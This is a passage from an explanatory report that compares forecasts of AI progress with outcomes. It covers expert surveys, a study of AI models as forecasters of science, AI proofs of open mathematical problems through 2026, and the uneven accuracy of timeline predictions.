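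However, most of the disagreement about the Millennium problems is probably real. The most optimistic tenth of experts gave at least a 95 per cent chance that AI will help solve one by 2040, while the most pessimistic tenth gave 10 per cent or less. The median of 60 per cent is therefore not a consensus. If AI does help solve one by then, the result will support a forecaster who said 95 per cent 9.5 times as strongly as one who said 10 per cent.

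When forecasters give a range instead of a single number, the institute can separate disagreement from doubt:

total variance = variance of the forecasters' central estimates + average variance within each forecaster's own range

LEAP asked experts to forecast AI's share of American electricity use in 2040. It attributed 46 per cent of the variance in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and 54 per cent to individual experts' own uncertainty. More than half of the variance would therefore remain even if the experts all agreed on a central estimate.

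### AI models as forecasters

AI models might predict scientific advances better than people do, since they have read far more of the literature. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked each model whether an advance would happen by a certain date, when it would appear, which of several methods would achieve it, and how the model itself would solve the problem.

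The models were good at picking the method from a list of options. GPT-5.4, the best of them, was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it had to propose a method without a list, its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the scientists did. All six models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time, when predicting whether an advance would happen. A forecaster who always said no would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

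The models' predicted dates for advances were also too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and three years for the older GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding that certain compounds could strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. The finding appeared in December 2025.

These results are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem, because every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. A good forecaster who considered a larger set of possible advances, including some that would take until 2030, would look too slow when judged only on the early ones. LLaMA 3.3's results support this explanation. It expected most things to happen soon and gave the most accurate dates, although it was the worst at picking methods.

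The yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. GPT-5.4 rejected the opioid finding because such a specific result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning is sound for a claim chosen at random, but the test mixed claims from published papers with altered versions of them. GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about, so the test can't be measuring foresight alone.

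Wu and colleagues found that the models predicted better when they could search the web for material published before their training data ended, especially on dates and on whether an advance would happen. Stronger models have come out since the test, but the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests that this kind of foresight improves slowly. The score for how specific the proposed methods were rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for agreement with what scientists later did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

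## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026: forecasts against results

Between mid-2025 and December 2026, AI reached several mathematical results whose dates people had predicted. Most of the predicted dates were too late, some by decades. In other sciences, forecasters seldom learn within a year or two whether a prediction was right.

### Olympiad gold and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition in which school pupils write full proofs for six problems. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts predicted in 2022 that an AI would win a gold medal in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a system that solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. This was five years earlier than the experts had predicted and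 ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. Liu (2026) records in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, while DeepMind's score was official.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that the best score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most other forecasters had expected even less.

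Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but they were right or fairly close on the other benchmarks.

The errors were much larger for problems that nobody had solved. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by December 2027. Demis Hassabis made the best forecast, suggesting that it would take about a year and a half. It took twenty months, although a company other than his found the solution.

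| Result | Who forecast it | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Open problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Millennium problem | Hassabis, January 2025 | mid-2026 | September 2026 |

### The open problems of 2026

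The first open problems that AI solved in 2026 were easy. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures of Paul Erdős, one of which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. OpenAI's model solved about five, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six.

Within months, AI helped resolve harder problems. In May an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. The counterexample is in three dimensions, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems,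 all with computer-checked proofs in Lean.

AI solved its first Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, on 8 September. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

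Mathematicians disagree about how much this settled. The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one solves it. OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force, so Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) counts the problem as resolved. Liu objects that the version without a force is more interesting and that mathematicians expect it to be much harder. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a proof of that version, written largely with AI. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not yet released the numerical part when Liu wrote.

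The Navier–Stokes proof also shows a limit of computer checking. Lean guarantees only the theorem written in Lean, which may differ from the version written for people. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the estimate in Lemma 8.6 is weaker in Lean than in the written proof. The theorem can still be correct, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof has to check it separately.

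On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open. In "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (November 2026), a committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof but wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on.

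On the same day, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis stated that every method of solving 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published its own refutation. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, so their conclusions are now unsupported.

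The Riemann hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced have real part 1/2. In early October an OpenAI model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

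Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. The proof also covers a family of related functions. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that Terence Tao had said on a podcast five weeks earlier that AI still could not touch this problem, and had suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

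- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several checking programs accept the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

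On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026).

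### Did the rate of solutions change?

Counted from 2000, the base rate for the six remaining Millennium problems was 3.9 per cent a year. In 2026 AI helped to solve two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and half of a third. If the rate λ had stayed the same, the probability of two or more solutions in one year would be:

P = 1 − exp(−λ) × (1 + λ)

Here exp(−λ) is the chance of no solution and λ × exp(−λ) is the chance of exactly one. If λ is 0.039, P is about 0.00075, or 1 in 1,300.

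This figure is too extreme because it treats the old rate as known, when that rate is estimated from a single solution. Sevilla and Erdil's method, which allows for that uncertainty, gives about 1 in 240. Testing 2026 is also suspect, since nobody would have picked that year without knowing the results. A forecaster who suspected in mid-2025 that AI was about to change the rate would have started counting then.

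| Chance of two or more solutions | In 2026 | Mid-2025 to end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate taken as exact | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 600 |
| Old rate uncertain | 1 in 240 | 1 in 110 |

Even 1 in 110 is strong evidence against the old rate. For the forecaster who in mid-2025 gave a 10 per cent chance to a rate ten times as high, one solution in eighteen months would have raised that chance to 46 per cent, and two raise it to 89 per cent.

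The new rate is much harder to estimate. From January to early December 2026 the open problems accumulated about 5.3 problem-years, and two solutions in that time imply a rate 58 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 210 times. The two solutions were also not independent. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on a related fluid equation.

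The problems that remain are probably harder for AI than those it has solved. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem, then moved them to Navier–Stokes once that looked most promising. The same system has thus made at least one serious, though short, attempt at each of the others without solving it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger sample of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9 per cent. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. People solved between 0.6 and 1 per cent of the open conjectures on the Wikipedia lists each year, so the model's full solutions amount to six to ten years of progress at that rate. The comparison is loose because nobody has shown that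 the two sets of problems are equally difficult.

The release also gives the number of attempts, which partly addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without complete Lean proofs could have issues. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen.

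Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result in this release took 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many. A company can therefore produce hundreds of ordinary results for a small fraction of what one famous problem costs, and the number of famous problems solved will depend partly on how much companies spend on them.

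Even if the rate changes, questions about it may resolve as no. LEAP's question about 2027 will almost certainly do so because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting rule, and Dan Mayland's forecast of 2 per cent will then score better than the median expert's 10 per cent. The 2030 question is open. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and that the institute had not yet decided about the Riemann prize, according to its president, Martin Bridson.

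### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, with the results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have made good predictions.

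| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
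| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and two were far too slow. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too optimistic.

Todd gives several reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued, and he had given too little weight to the chance that it would speed up further. He also treated a rise in test scores from 2 to 4 per cent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12, when it is closer to one from 10 to 20, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

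He made a different kind of mistake about open problems, expecting a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Many mathematicians shared this reasonable guess, but AI went from Olympiad gold to a Millennium problem in fourteen months.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that after the summer's results she first judged the prediction clearly wrong, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

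### Forecasts that were too fast

Other scorecards give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. By September 2026 five had come due, and four of those had failed because they were too fast:

- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023.
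- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was Olympiad gold by 2025, on which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had bet. Both had considered it unlikely, with Yudkowsky putting the chance above 16 per cent and Christiano below 8 per cent.

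The two scorecards differ mainly because they cover different forecasts, and neither uses a random sample. Todd relied heavily on test scores and on a panel he belongs to, while AI Forecast Ledger looks for the most prominent public predictions.

Timing also biases the results. A forecast that an event will happen in 2054 can be graded in 2026 only if the event has already happened, and then it counts as too slow. A forecast for 2025 counts as too fast if the event had not happened by then. This is the same problem as leaving unsolved conjectures out of a base rate. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date are fairer evidence because they can miss in either direction. Most of those that Todd graded were too low.

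The accuracy of a forecast also depends on its subject. Forecasters expected slower progress than occurred on tests and proofs, which an AI can complete on its own. Three of the four failures in the ledger concern work that people do in companies and hospitals, where employers, customers and regulators also have to change what they do. Economic growth fits this pattern. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that it has had none. A forecaster who raised every estimate in proportion to the surprise in mathematics would have been wrong about the economy.

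### A proof that nobody can read yet

The Riemann proof is a discovery if that means a new and correct result, but it has provided less understanding than such a result normally would. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians can get some of the benefit of a proof without understanding it. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, they had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. The proof made all of them unconditional, however hard it is to read. Yates expects it to have little direct effect on most people's lives.

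The rest of the benefit depends on people learning the methods and using them elsewhere, and that work has only begun. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the version in ordinary mathematical language is about 60,000 pages long; Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he checked both versions and found no errors.

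Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide doesn't fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves a key bound unproved. Mathematicians can therefore follow the outline, but they still have to trust the computer for the hardest part.

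Tao has argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining proofs and finding the right ones. When a result will be proved and when people will understand the proof are therefore separate predictions. Understanding may follow soon after the proof, since the Lean proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days and AI can also help write explanations. AI systems may also build on formal results that no person has read. A lack of human understanding would then limit further proofs less than it limits what people gain from them.

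### Will other sciences follow?

One reason to think mathematics leads the other sciences by a few years is that general-purpose models found many of the 2026 proofs, and the same models write code and read papers in biology and chemistry. If the gap between answering exam questions and producing new insights was small in mathematics, it may be small elsewhere too. Zador adds that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. If combining existing ideas from many fields was enough for that proof, the even larger literatures of other sciences may also contain ideas that no specialist has had time to combine.

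The opposing argument is that mathematics is unusually easy for an AI to practise. An AI can check its own proofs at almost no cost, during both training and use, without waiting for a laboratory. It can therefore tolerate a high failure rate. OpenAI's model failed on ten problems out of eleven, which would be too expensive if each attempt needed a costly experiment. A proof also depends only on definitions and earlier theorems, which are all written down, whereas a biologist often lacks measurements that reasoning alone cannot supply.

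Progress has been uneven even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. Progress had been slower before, with the record standing at 28 from 2006 to 2024. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled whether ranks have an upper limit. A computer can readily confirm that a given curve reaches such a rank, so easy checking alone does not produce a breakthrough.

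AI's ability to suggest good ideas will probably carry over to other sciences better than its speed will. Computer science has already followed mathematics, with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Theoretical physics and other work that researchers can check by calculation should come next, then fields with quick experiments, with medicine among the last.

For medicine, the most informative test is whether drugs based on ideas from AI succeed more often in Phase II. So far they have not, but companies chose the targets and molecules for those drugs years before the models of 2026 existed. Even at Insilico's pace, Phase II results for a target picked with today's AI would not arrive until about 2031.
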